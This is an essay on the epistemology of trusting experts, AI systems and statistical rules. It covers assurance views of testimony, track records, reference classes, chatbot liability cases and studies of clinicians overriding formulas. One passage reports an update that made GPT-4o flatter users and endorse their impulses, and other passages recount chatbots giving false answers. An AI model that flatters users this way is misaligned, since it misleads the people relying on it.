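Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, also think that we can trust artefacts, but for a different reason. They borrow an example from Katherine Hawley in which a colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You may rely on him to do it again, but you aren't entitled to feel betrayed if he doesn't, because he had no duty to feed you. Kelp and Simion conclude that trust goes with expecting something of someone in the sense that they *ought* to do it. They argue that such norms apply to AI systems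 because these systems have functions. A diagnostic program ought to detect tumours, just as a heart ought to pump blood.

Meeting such a norm may have little to do with telling the truth. Adam Carter objects that YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching, could do so perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion answer that the system would then be trustworthy *at keeping people watching*. Their answer is consistent, but it means a user has to find out what a program is for before she can learn anything from hearing it called trustworthy. Even a program that ought to find tumours can't explain itself or make amends when it misses one.

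### Whom to blame and what is true

The most direct objection to these arguments is that knowing who is to blame for a mistake doesn't help establish what is true. Suppose the junior doctor can consult either a radiologist who signs every report or a program that nobody stands behind. Each is right 90% of the time, and neither's mistakes are related to hers. If both answers start out equally likely, she should be 75% confident in either source when it disagrees with her, even though only the radiologist would have to answer for a mistake.

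Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, presses this point against Moran. He grants that an assurance may give its hearer a practical reason to trust the speaker, but denies that it is enough to give him an "epistemic" reason, one that helps to justify the belief. Moran compares assuring someone to making a promise, and Schmitt finds three differences:

- A promise needs acceptance. If I offer to weed the garden and you just shrug, you can't rebuke me for not doing it. An assurance needs only that you hear and understand it.
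- A promise gives you a good reason to rely on me even if I made it irresponsibly, since I am still bound by it. On Moran's own account, an assurance gives a good reason for belief only if the speaker meets further conditions, such as sincerity and having taken proper care.
- A half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one. A half-hearted assurance gives a weaker reason to believe.

The difference over care is the most damaging, because taking responsibility for a claim doesn't make it true. Hinchman, who defends a version of the assurance view, finds the same weakness in McMyler's book. Near the end of the book, McMyler adds that the speaker must be competent and reliable, and Hinchman observes that only this condition then seems to connect the speaker's words to the truth.

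A related dispute is whether experts need the public's trust to have authority. Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik think they do, at least on matters that affect the public. Watson (2025) disagrees in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, using the example of Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth who was right even though nobody believed her. He adds that her neighbours weren't necessarily at fault, since people can't be expected to recognise an authority without evidence.

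### Why exposure to challenge can keep a source accurate

The objection assumes that the radiologist would be right 90% of the time whether or not anyone could challenge her. A defender of answerability can reply that sources are often accurate *because* people can challenge them. Graham explains in a similar way why an assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker. She probably wouldn't have given him a right to complain, and so to impose a sanction, without good grounds. He compares this to speed limits, which only the police can enforce, though every driver has reason to expect that most other cars will stay near the limit. Likewise, the junior doctor can benefit from the radiologist's fear of the surgeon's complaints.

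On this reply, assurance is a kind of evidence, which is a concession to Moran's critics. Answerability is then relevant to truth, but valuable only where it works.

Asking for reasons can also reveal something that an overall score conceals. Suppose that on 800 of the 1,000 X-rays the radiologist can point to the features that decided her answer, and she is right on 760 of them. On the other 200 she has only a hunch, and is right on 140. Her total is still 900. The junior doctor is right 75% of the time on both groups, and their mistakes are independent within each. The 300 disagreements then divide as follows:

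| When the junior doctor asks "Why?" | Disagreements | Radiologist right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist points to features | 220 | 190 | 86% |
| The radiologist has only a hunch | 80 | 35 | 44% |

So the junior doctor should side with the radiologist when the radiologist can give a reason, and otherwise keep her own answer. This would bring her total to 910, compared with 900 if she always defers. The gain depends entirely on the reasons being a sign of accuracy. If a source could fluently explain any answer, right or wrong, its explanations would not help her divide the group of 300.

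Sanctions can work less well. Suppose patients sue over missed tumours but never over needless biopsies. A nervous radiologist might start answering "yes" instead of "no" on 40 borderline X-rays, only ten of which show tumours. She catches ten more tumours but raises 30 more false alarms, so her score falls from 900 to 880. Patients may be better off, since a missed tumour does more harm than a needless biopsy, but her answers are less often true.

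A track record also depends on the conditions that produced it. An adviser who is right 90% of the time because an inspector checks his work may do much worse when the inspector leaves. His clients could still cite his record, but it would only show how well he did under inspection. A defender of track records could reply that the clients should rely on results from conditions like the present ones. That is true, but they can only do so if they know whether anyone still checks his work.

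Software differs from people in that the threat of inspection doesn't affect how a program behaves, so complaints have to reach someone who can change it. If a hospital discovers that a program mistakes old scars for tumours, the makers may be able to correct every copy at once, which no medical school can do for radiologists. If nobody collects the complaints, every copy will keep making the same mistake.

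### Can a machine give its word?

By Hinchman's definition, telling requires a speaker who intends to give the hearer an entitlement. The X-ray program has no intentions, so it doesn't tell anyone anything. Whether a chatbot has intentions is more controversial, since it produces sentences that would count as telling if a person had written them.

*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis at Virginia Tech, assumes that present-day AI systems probably lack the intentions that testimony requires. It proposes that we treat them *as if* they were human testifiers, as a scientist may use one thing as a model of another. It rejects the usual response of revising the concept of testimony or inventing a new one for machines. The proposal draws on Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science, and the thesis applies it to Amber Ross's work on when to defer to opaque systems.

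Comparing a chatbot to a human adviser seems useful for deciding how far to believe it. We can ask whether it knows the subject, whether it has been right before and whether other sources agree. But an analogy can hold in some respects and not in others. A billiard-ball model of a gas represents the motion of molecules but not their colour. Similarly, we can treat a chatbot as an adviser when estimating its accuracy and still have no one to complain to, unless a person or institution answers for it.

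Users may also find it hard to tell who is answerable. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, asks whether the rights to complain and to pass challenges back to the speaker apply to testimony online. These rights are not much use to a reader who can't identify the speaker, and a customer using a shop's chat window may not know whether a person, the shop or a software supplier is responsible for the reply.

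### Who answers for a chatbot

A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia faced this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't allow claims after travel, a rule stated on another page of the website, and it refused to refund the difference.

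Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt didn't have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

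The case fits the assurance view fairly well. The chatbot couldn't invite Moffatt's trust, but Air Canada did by offering the chatbot to customers as a place to ask about its fares. He could pass the challenge back to the airline even though nobody there had written or believed the false answer. But the tribunal's decision didn't make the chatbot more accurate. The decision isn't binding on other courts, and 812 dollars is little deterrent to an airline.

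A later American case had the opposite outcome. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and the company had warned users that ChatGPT could make mistakes. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that the statement had harmed him.

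The two decisions are consistent, because Moffatt was a customer who had acted on what a chatbot told him, while Walters was complaining about what a chatbot had told someone else. But they suggest how a company might limit its responsibility. Hinchman notes that a speaker can assert something while preventing her hearer from taking it as a telling, so that he can't hold her to account for it. A warning that answers may be wrong does something similar. It doesn't change the program's accuracy, but it weakens one of the pressures that might have made the program better. A user who reads the warning learns that she may have to check the answers herself.

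It is unclear whether an institution can answer for a claim that none of its members believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a similar puzzle about a United Nations commission on population. Its members divided up the research, so until the report came out, none of them believed or had the evidence for a statement in it that combined trends across the Americas. Yet the commission seems to have testified to it. Miranda Fricker defends an assurance view for such cases, on which the group's own assurance justifies the reader's belief. Jennifer Lackey thinks the justification comes from the reliability of the group's statement.

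The commission could still have answered a challenge, because each researcher could have defended one part of the statement. A hospital that adopts the X-ray program is in a weaker position. It can take responsibility for the program's answers, compensate patients for its mistakes, and give reasons for choosing it, such as the 900 right answers. But if a patient asks why the program found a tumour in her lung, the hospital may be unable to say until a radiologist looks at the image.

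### Trusting the network around a program

Fei Song proposes that we direct our trust at the whole network a program belongs to. As Kelp and Simion report, she accepts that trust requires goodwill, and concludes that today's AI systems can be reliable but not trustworthy. But other parts of their networks do have goodwill. Song thinks that we can and should trust a network if the parts with goodwill are trustworthy and the parts without it are reliable. A patient could then trust the clinic as a network of doctors, managers and an X-ray program, without having to trust the program itself.

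One of Kelp and Simion's two objections is that Song criticises their view for implying that AI systems can betray us, while her own implies that networks can, which they find no more or less plausible. This seems to overlook a difference between the two. People commonly feel betrayed by hospitals and banks, and can often point to a commitment that somebody made on the institution's behalf. Nobody made a commitment on behalf of a program that its users found on an abandoned website.

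Their other objection is stronger. A network can treat some people unjustly even if every part of it works with perfect goodwill or reliability, and Song's view implies that we should trust it anyway. Suppose the clinic's program is accurate, its doctors are kind and its office promptly sends every patient with a suspicious X-ray a letter in English. Patients who can't read English miss their biopsies. No one has acted with ill will and nothing has malfunctioned, but these patients shouldn't trust the clinic to find their tumours.

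Song could reply that managers with real goodwill would have noticed who wasn't turning up. That may be true, but then the clinic needs more than well-meaning staff and reliable equipment. Somebody has to be responsible for how the parts work together, and the patients who missed their biopsies need a way to reach that person.

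## How much a track record can prove

A patient who can't read an X-ray may still have to choose between two people who can. One radiologist tells her that she has a tumour, and another tells her that she doesn't. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem and lists five kinds of evidence that could help her:

- the arguments that each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
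- whether other experts agree with one of them;
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the bodies that award degrees and licences;
- signs that one of them has an interest in the answer or is biased;
- their track records.

A layperson has trouble using experts' arguments, because most of the premises belong to a field she doesn't know. Goldman thinks she can still learn something by watching experts argue. If one radiologist rebuts every point the other makes and gets no rebuttal in return, the first probably knows more. But a well-coached witness can also seem quick and well informed.

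Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copy each other. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a tumour. If a radiologist who is right 90% of the time says there is one, the probability rises to 90%. If a second, equally accurate and fully independent radiologist agrees, it rises to almost 99%. If the second always repeats the first, it stays at 90%. Goldman shows that the second radiologist's agreement also adds nothing if he repeats the first's opinion only 80% of the time, provided that he is just as likely to repeat it when it is wrong as when it is right. So a small group of independent experts can outweigh a large group of followers.

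Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. That is a good reason to be wary of company-sponsored studies, though it doesn't show which of them were wrong.

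Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check some answers she couldn't have worked out herself, because a question can be hard at one time and easy at another. In 2000, only an astronomer could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a driver who has no idea why her car won't start can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked. Checking a reading of an X-ray is slightly harder, because the patient needs a pathologist to read the biopsy.

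Track records also support other items on the list, because once novices have verified that some people are experts, they have reason to trust those whom these experts train or recommend. But a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices are extremely unlikely to settle such disputes by assessing the issue themselves, but it is also sceptical about his alternative.

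### Small samples

Suppose a program has read 20 X-rays and got 18 right. Its score is 90%, the same as the source's in the opening case, but luck can shift a score a lot over only 20 cases. Using a 95% confidence interval, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If it had got 900 right out of 1,000, the range would be about 88% to 92%.

The junior doctor, who is right 75% of the time, wants to know whether the program is better than she is. A program no better than she is would have about a one-in-eleven chance of getting at least 18 out of 20 right. If a salesman tried out eleven such programs, he would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one that scored that well. So she should ask how many programs he tried before picking this one to show her.

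Luck is a smaller worry when a question has many possible answers. Goldman points out that a doctor may have to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. Even if there were only 100, with one right choice for each patient, someone picking at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of being right three times in a row. Three successes would therefore be strong evidence that a doctor wasn't guessing, but weak evidence that she was highly accurate, since a doctor who is right 60% of the time will get three in a row right more than one time in five.

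Even a perfect record can't rule out a low error rate. Suppose a program reads 300 X-rays without a mistake. A program with a 1% error rate would do the same about 5% of the time, so an error rate of about 1% is still just plausible. (As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate is three divided by the number of cases.) In a hospital that takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, a 1% error rate would mean 500 mistakes. To bring the highest plausible rate down to one in 10,000, the program would have to read 30,000 X-rays without a mistake.

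More cases would solve this problem, but collecting them can take too long. A clinic that takes 300 X-rays a month would need more than eight years to reach 30,000, and by then it would probably be using a different program. When failures are rare but very harmful, users need another reason for confidence, such as knowing how the source works or having a second person check its answers.

### The choice of reference class

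Even a large sample can consist mostly of cases unlike the one in question. Suppose the 1,000 X-rays in the opening case include 900 ordinary ones and 100 from patients with a rare lung disease. If the source was right about 855 of the ordinary ones and 45 of the others, it still got 900 right overall. But it was right about only 45% of the patients with the disease, which is no better than tossing a coin.

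Suppose the junior doctor is right 75% of the time about these patients too. If she and the source disagree about one of them, the source has only about a 21% chance of being right, assuming that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that the two make mistakes independently. She should keep her own answer, even though the source has the higher overall score. That score would also fall to about 70% if the same source were used in a specialist clinic where half the patients had the disease.

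The narrowest class that fits her patient may contain too few cases to be useful. Of the 100 patients with the disease, perhaps 12 had their X-rays taken on a portable scanner, and only one of those was under 30. If her new patient is also under 30 and had a portable scan, she has only that one case to go on. Even if the source got it right, one correct answer is almost no evidence of how reliable the source is for patients like hers.

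Reliabilists, who judge a belief by the reliability of the process behind it, face a version of this difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). When the junior doctor believes the source about a patient with the rare disease, one could describe the process in many ways:

- believing this source about chest X-rays, which is 90% reliable;
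- believing this source about patients with the disease, which is 45% reliable;
- believing this source about this patient on this particular morning, which happens only once.

Reliabilists have to explain which description of the process settles whether her belief is justified. They can't just choose the narrowest, because it would cover only a single case. A process that happens only once is right either every time or never, so every true belief would count as justified and every false one as unjustified.

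James Beebe (2004) proposed, roughly, dividing the cases until no further division changes how often the process succeeds, and then using the broadest class that remains. By this rule, the junior doctor should separate patients with the disease from the rest, but she needn't separate Monday's patients from Tuesday's.

This is a sensible description of the class she wants, but she still needs a way to find it. If the hospital recorded 100 irrelevant facts about each patient and tested each fact at the 5% threshold that researchers often use, about five would appear to affect the source's accuracy by chance. Some idea of why the source might fail would help her tell real differences from accidental ones. Someone who knows that the disease leaves scars that look like tumours has a reason to check those patients separately.

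A more detailed record would solve part of the problem. The hospital could publish separate scores for each disease, age group and type of scanner. But it can't give a score for a feature that nobody recorded, or for a kind of case that has never come up. For those, the user needs someone who understands the source or can judge the case.

### A score from another hospital

A program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how much a change of setting can matter. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, made the program. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre.

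One way to test such a program is to measure how often it gives a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than a patient who didn't. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Epic had reported figures of 76% to 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the program missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays, and about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

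The program's overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. By these figures, the program classified about 80% of the stays correctly. Predicting "no sepsis" for every stay would have been correct about 93% of the time, but would have missed every patient with sepsis.

Epic's figures may have been accurate for the patients on whom the company tested the program. Sepsis also has several definitions, and a program's score depends partly on which one the testers use. In either case, a hospital needs a better record. Before any doctor relies on the program, the hospital can run it on its own past patients and count how many cases it would have caught.

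### When the source changes

Even a local record describes a source as it was during the test. People usually change gradually, but a software company can replace a program overnight and keep the same name.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time, and the June version 51% on the same questions. An early draft used only prime numbers and reported a much larger fall, from about 98% to 2%. A model that always answered "prime" would get every question on that test right, whether or not it could identify primes, so the choice of cases exaggerated the effect of the change.

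In April 2025, OpenAI misjudged an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model much more likely to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had generally done well in OpenAI's tests and in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the update measured flattery.

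A new version can be better overall and still make mistakes its users don't expect. Suppose a new version of the X-ray program corrects 60 of the old one's 100 mistakes but makes 40 new ones. Its score rises from 900 to 920, but half of its 80 remaining mistakes are on X-rays that the old version got right. A doctor who had learned to double-check patients with scarred lungs might now be double-checking the wrong patients.

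Such side effects are hard to rule out because training adjusts many numerical settings together, so an attempt to improve one kind of answer can affect others. The old record is still some evidence about the new version, especially if the makers changed little, but users can't tell from the record itself how strong that evidence is.

The makers can run the new version on the same 1,000 X-rays, perhaps in an afternoon. This is a fair test only if the program didn't learn from those X-rays, so they will need new ones from time to time. A new record for each version would solve the problem for users who know which version they have. Users also need somebody to tell them when the version changes, because they can't learn that from a record.

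### Fields where nobody can mark the answers

Biopsies can show which readings of an X-ray were right, but Sarah McGrath points out that ethics has no such independent check. In the podcast episode *#13 Sarah McGrath*, Pierson and Gibert asked her how people could identify moral experts, and she compared the task with choosing a weather app. If two apps disagree about whether it will rain in the next half hour, anyone can go outside and see. But the philosophers Peter Singer and Christine Korsgaard hold rival moral theories, and people have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of them is right.

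Studying ethics doesn't solve the problem. Singer suggests that moral experts are people who reason well, know the main theories and the relevant facts, and have time to think. McGrath replies that many philosophy professors meet these conditions and still disagree, so some of them must be wrong.

She doesn't conclude that deferring about ethics is wrong in principle. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she treats our doubts about moral experts as a puzzle for people who believe in moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them. Yet it seems odd for a man to say he is a vegetarian only because his wife told him eating meat is wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* replies that this is odd in the same way that deferring to an equal on any subject is odd.

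McGrath thinks someone could still earn a kind of moral track record. Suppose you and I have often disagreed about moral questions, and more often than not I have later come to agree with you. It might then be reasonable for me to think you are more likely to be right about the questions we still disagree about.

If people often come to agree with an authority, that record seems to be evidence of good judgment when experience changed their minds, as when someone thinks nursing homes are always a betrayal until he has to care for his own father. It is weaker evidence when the authority persuaded them, since a charismatic cult leader could have the same record with his followers. The record measures persuasiveness, and it measures accuracy only if people's views tend to improve as they change.

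Pierson and Gibert asked whether history could provide a larger record. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on the treatment of animals, and John Stuart Mill on the position of women. Both were utilitarians, so perhaps today's utilitarians deserve extra credence. McGrath allowed that such a history would count in their favour, but she wanted to compare it with the records of Kantians and others. These examples also resemble the salesman's best program. To score utilitarians fairly, we would have to count the causes on which they were wrong as well. Even then, we would be marking all their answers by our current moral views.

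When a track record can't show whose judgment is more reliable, other evidence can help. McGrath has argued that on hotly contested moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect that our opponents are mistaken than that we are. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) discusses Nathan King's objection that abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had distorted their opponents' judgment. McGrath accepts this but asks whether any present-day controversy is as clear. Sherman tentatively argues that the controversies over same-sex marriage and equality for women are.

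Sherman admits we have no independent check showing that financial interests make people's *moral* views less accurate. But we know they distort other kinds of views, so it is reasonable to expect them to distort moral ones too. This is Goldman's evidence from interests, and we can use it without knowing which moral answers are right.

### Cognitive islands

Ethics may not be the only field with this problem. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* defines a cognitive island as a field in which only experts can identify other experts. Outsiders to such a field have no test of expertise whose results they can understand, and the field is not linked to another that has one.

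Outsiders can check particle physics indirectly. Most people can't tell a good paper on particle physics from nonsense, but they can tell whether a nuclear power station works, and the engineers who build power stations rely on particle physics. Ethics and art criticism are more plausible examples of what Nguyen calls islands, fields that outsiders can't check even indirectly. He doesn't try to prove that they are islands, and he thinks isolation comes in degrees. He suggests that high finance before the mortgage crash was only partly isolated, because outsiders could check it, though with great difficulty.

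Michael Cholbi has argued that moral advice is useless because only people who don't need it can recognise good advisers. Nguyen answers that most people are neither complete novices nor complete experts. A teacher who has caught a student plagiarising may reason well but slowly, and have a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions faster. If he has to decide today, it makes sense to ask her.

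But people choosing advisers on an island have to rely largely on their own judgment, and an obvious method is to see who agrees with them. Whether this works depends on how good their judgment already is. Suppose moral questions have yes-or-no answers and everyone's mistakes are independent. The table shows how often an adviser would agree with someone who is right 80% of the time and with someone who is right 30% of the time.

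| Adviser's accuracy | Agrees with the person who is right 80% of the time | Agrees with the person who is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 34% |
| 60% | 56% | 46% |
| 20% | 32% | 62% |

Someone who judges three advisers by how often they agree with them will prefer the best adviser if their own judgment is good and the worst if it is bad. Someone who is right exactly half the time would agree with all three equally often and learn nothing about which is best.

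Even someone with good judgment can choose the worse adviser if he shares her mistakes. An adviser with exactly the same opinions as the first person would be right 80% of the time but always agree with her, so she would prefer him to the one who is right 90% of the time. Nguyen discusses a similar worry, that if we rate people by how far they agree with us, we can never judge anyone to be better than we are. He replies that we can also consider *how* we came to agree. For example, an adviser may regularly offer arguments that change our minds, or explain our own intuitions better than we can.

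This reply shows how people with fairly good judgment can improve, but it offers much less to people with bad judgment, who may find bad arguments convincing and choose advisers who make them worse. Nguyen calls the result a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or ill will. A racist who sincerely looks for moral guidance may choose a more committed racist as a guide. Listening to everyone equally doesn't solve the problem either. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, this policy led people towards the truth only if those who were more confident were also more likely to be right.

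Nguyen also argues that a society can't license experts on a cognitive island in a way that everyone accepts, because people with different moral views will choose different experts. Ratings of moral advice don't solve this problem, because the raters have to use the judgment that is in question.

A longer record doesn't help here, because 10,000 moral verdicts that nobody can check prove no more than ten. McGrath thinks we get some feedback, for example when unrest suggests that a society is unjust, but it is slow and open to dispute. A person who needs advice now has to rely on other evidence from Goldman's list, such as arguments she can follow and signs that the adviser has a personal stake in the answer. If she asks her brother whether they should move their mother into a nursing home, she can at least consider whether he expects to get the house.

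## Whether case-by-case judgment improves on a reliable rule

Moral verdicts are hard to score, but a prediction about a tumour, a new employee or a defendant on bail usually turns out right or wrong. Researchers in these fields have compared experts who judge each case with rules that treat every case the same way for about 70 years. Their studies test whether people can find the exceptions that Aristotle argued general rules have.

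### The broken leg

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist with a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. The formula gives a 90% chance that he will go tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. Because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, no sensible sociologist would stick with its prediction.

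The formula's makers could add an exception for one event, but the professor might instead miss his train or get arrested, and nobody can list every such event in advance. So a person who watches for them seems bound to improve on the formula.

Meehl nevertheless thought people with a good formula should overrule it very seldom. A broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception, because anyone can see the plaster cast and a man wearing one almost certainly won't go out. When a psychologist overrules a formula because a patient seemed evasive, she may have misread the patient, and evasiveness may have little to do with the outcome.

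The number of exceptions also matters. In the running example, the source is right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays. Suppose 20 of its 100 mistakes involve evidence as plain as a broken leg, such as an old scan showing that the spot hasn't grown for 20 years. If the junior doctor overrides the source on only those 20 X-rays, the number of correct answers rises to 920. But if she also follows her hunches on another 80 X-rays, correcting 20 more mistakes and spoiling 60 right answers, the number drops to 880, below the 900 she would get by never overriding the source.

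She comes out ahead only if she is much more likely to override a wrong answer than a right one. The source gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so if she overrides 10% of its right answers, she must also override 90% of its wrong ones to break even. If her mistakes are unrelated to the source's, she disagrees with 75% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. She is then only three times as likely to disagree with a wrong answer as with a right one, and she would need to be nine times as likely to break even. She would need to be about 32 times as likely with a source that is right 97% of the time, but only one and a half times as likely with one that is right 60% of the time. A more reliable source is therefore harder to improve on by overriding it, even if her own skill stays the same.

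### Experts compared with formulas

Meehl's book also reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas made predictions from the same evidence. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, 2000), the best-known later review, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. It compared "clinical" predictions, which a person makes by weighing the evidence in their head, with "mechanical" predictions, which come from a fixed procedure such as a formula. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average.

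In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout report Grove and Meehl's earlier count of these studies, from 1996. In that count, 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and eight clearly favoured the clinician. The eight had nothing obvious in common that would identify a field where clinicians excel. The clinicians also often had more information than the formula. Aegisdottir (2006) reached a similar result from 67 studies spanning 56 years, and in the most rigorous group of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate.

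These reviews have limits. In nearly half of the 136 studies, the formula only matched the clinician, though a tie still favors the formula if it is cheaper. The reviews cover only questions for which somebody had built a formula and recorded the outcomes. Above all, they mostly compare an expert alone with a formula alone, so they don't settle what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it.

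Some experts complain that the comparison is unfair because a formula can use only information expressed in numbers. Bishop and Trout reply that people can put almost anything into numbers. One formula for predicting how long psychiatric patients will stay in hospital uses a clinician's rating of how well each patient understands their own condition, and it predicts better than the clinician who supplies the rating. They add that extra impressions often make predictions worse. Hiring managers, admissions officers and parole boards who hold unstructured interviews predict less well than they would from the written file alone.

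In 1970, Lewis Goldberg tested case-by-case judgment more directly. He asked 29 clinical psychologists to decide from personality-test scores whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. He then built a formula for each psychologist that imitated their decisions as closely as possible. In 26 of the 29 comparisons, the formula was right more often than the psychologist.

The formula kept each psychologist's general tendencies and dropped their departures from those tendencies in particular cases. If those departures had been good responses to unusual patients, the formula would have done worse than the psychologists. So for nearly all of these psychologists, the departures did more harm than good. But the psychologists had only a page of test scores to go on, and a psychologist who meets the patient might notice something that isn't on the page.

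### The argument against making exceptions

Bishop and Trout use the term "selective defection" for following a rule in general but overruling it in cases that look exceptional. If a rule is more reliable than an expert, they argue, it is more likely to be right when the two disagree. An expert who keeps overruling it will therefore be right less often in the long run than if she had followed it.

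This is close to the track-record argument for preemption and has the same gap, because an expert may be able to pick out the cases where the rule is wrong.

In *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, Bishop and Trout (2002) cite experiments in which researchers gave people a rule's predictions and let them override it, sometimes after telling them that the rule was more accurate than experts. People saw more exceptions to the rule than there really were, and did worse than if they had just followed it. Being an expert usually made no difference. Bishop and Trout conclude that overriding such a rule is a good idea "only in very unusual circumstances".

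They blame overconfidence, citing a 1977 study in which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about common causes of death and had them give odds that their answers were right. People were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more.

Those figures count against Lackey's suggestion that people make an exception whenever they are certain that an expert is wrong. Suppose someone is right 73% of the time when she feels certain, and the expert is right 90% of the time. If both answers start out equally likely and the two people's mistakes are independent, she has only about a 23% chance of being right when she feels certain and the expert disagrees.

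People often can't learn from such mistakes because they don't find out about them. A manager who turns down an applicant never sees how that person would have done in the job. When people do find out, they may explain the mistake away. Gamblers who recorded their thoughts about football bets talked more about their losses than their wins, but mostly to argue that they had lost because of a fluke.

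The main exception Bishop and Trout allow is that experts can sometimes improve on a rule if they have a well-supported theory of the subject, especially when it points to something the rule leaves out. Their example of a rule that experts understand uses a patient's age, a scan, a biopsy grade and the blood level of a protein called PSA to predict how far his prostate cancer has spread. A doctor who knows that her patient takes finasteride, a drug that roughly halves PSA, can explain why the rule is likely to be wrong for him, and in which direction.

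They add that such an advantage is usually temporary, because the rule's makers can include the new fact in the next version. That seems right for a common drug, but it is less convincing for facts too rare for anyone to have data on, which is why the broken leg was a problem.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

The early experiments used fairly small groups and artificial tasks. Economists have since studied overrides in workplaces and courts, where people know the setting and their decisions have consequences.

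In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem. Half of the workers whose employment had ended had stayed 99 days or less, including the first few weeks in paid training. The companies gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

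The test contained useful information. Among workers who had left by the time the data ended, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Workers whom the companies hired after introducing the test also stayed longer than those hired without it. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, puts that gain at about 15%. (NBER is the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation.)

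To find out whether managers improved on the test, the researchers counted "exceptions", cases where a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour. Their data covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they had learned something important about an applicant, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

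For some of the companies, the researchers could also measure how much each worker produced per hour, and they found no sign that exceptions increased it. This is some evidence against the possibility that these managers were giving up some loyalty in return for better work.

The study was not a randomised experiment. The researchers couldn't see job offers, so if a manager's green applicants all turned her down and she hired others, she would appear to have made exceptions even though she had no choice. Another manager might have faced an unusually weak group of green applicants. The researchers tried to allow for both problems, but data of this kind can't completely rule them out. The result also covers managers' exceptions taken together, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent, though the companies had no easy way to tell which.

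### The few judges who beat the algorithm

Bail decisions are harder to study. In many American courts, a judge decides whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail or at home, and an algorithm may recommend one or the other. When the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, researchers can see whether he misses his court date or commits a crime. But they can't see what a defendant would have done at home if the judge jails him against the algorithm's recommendation.

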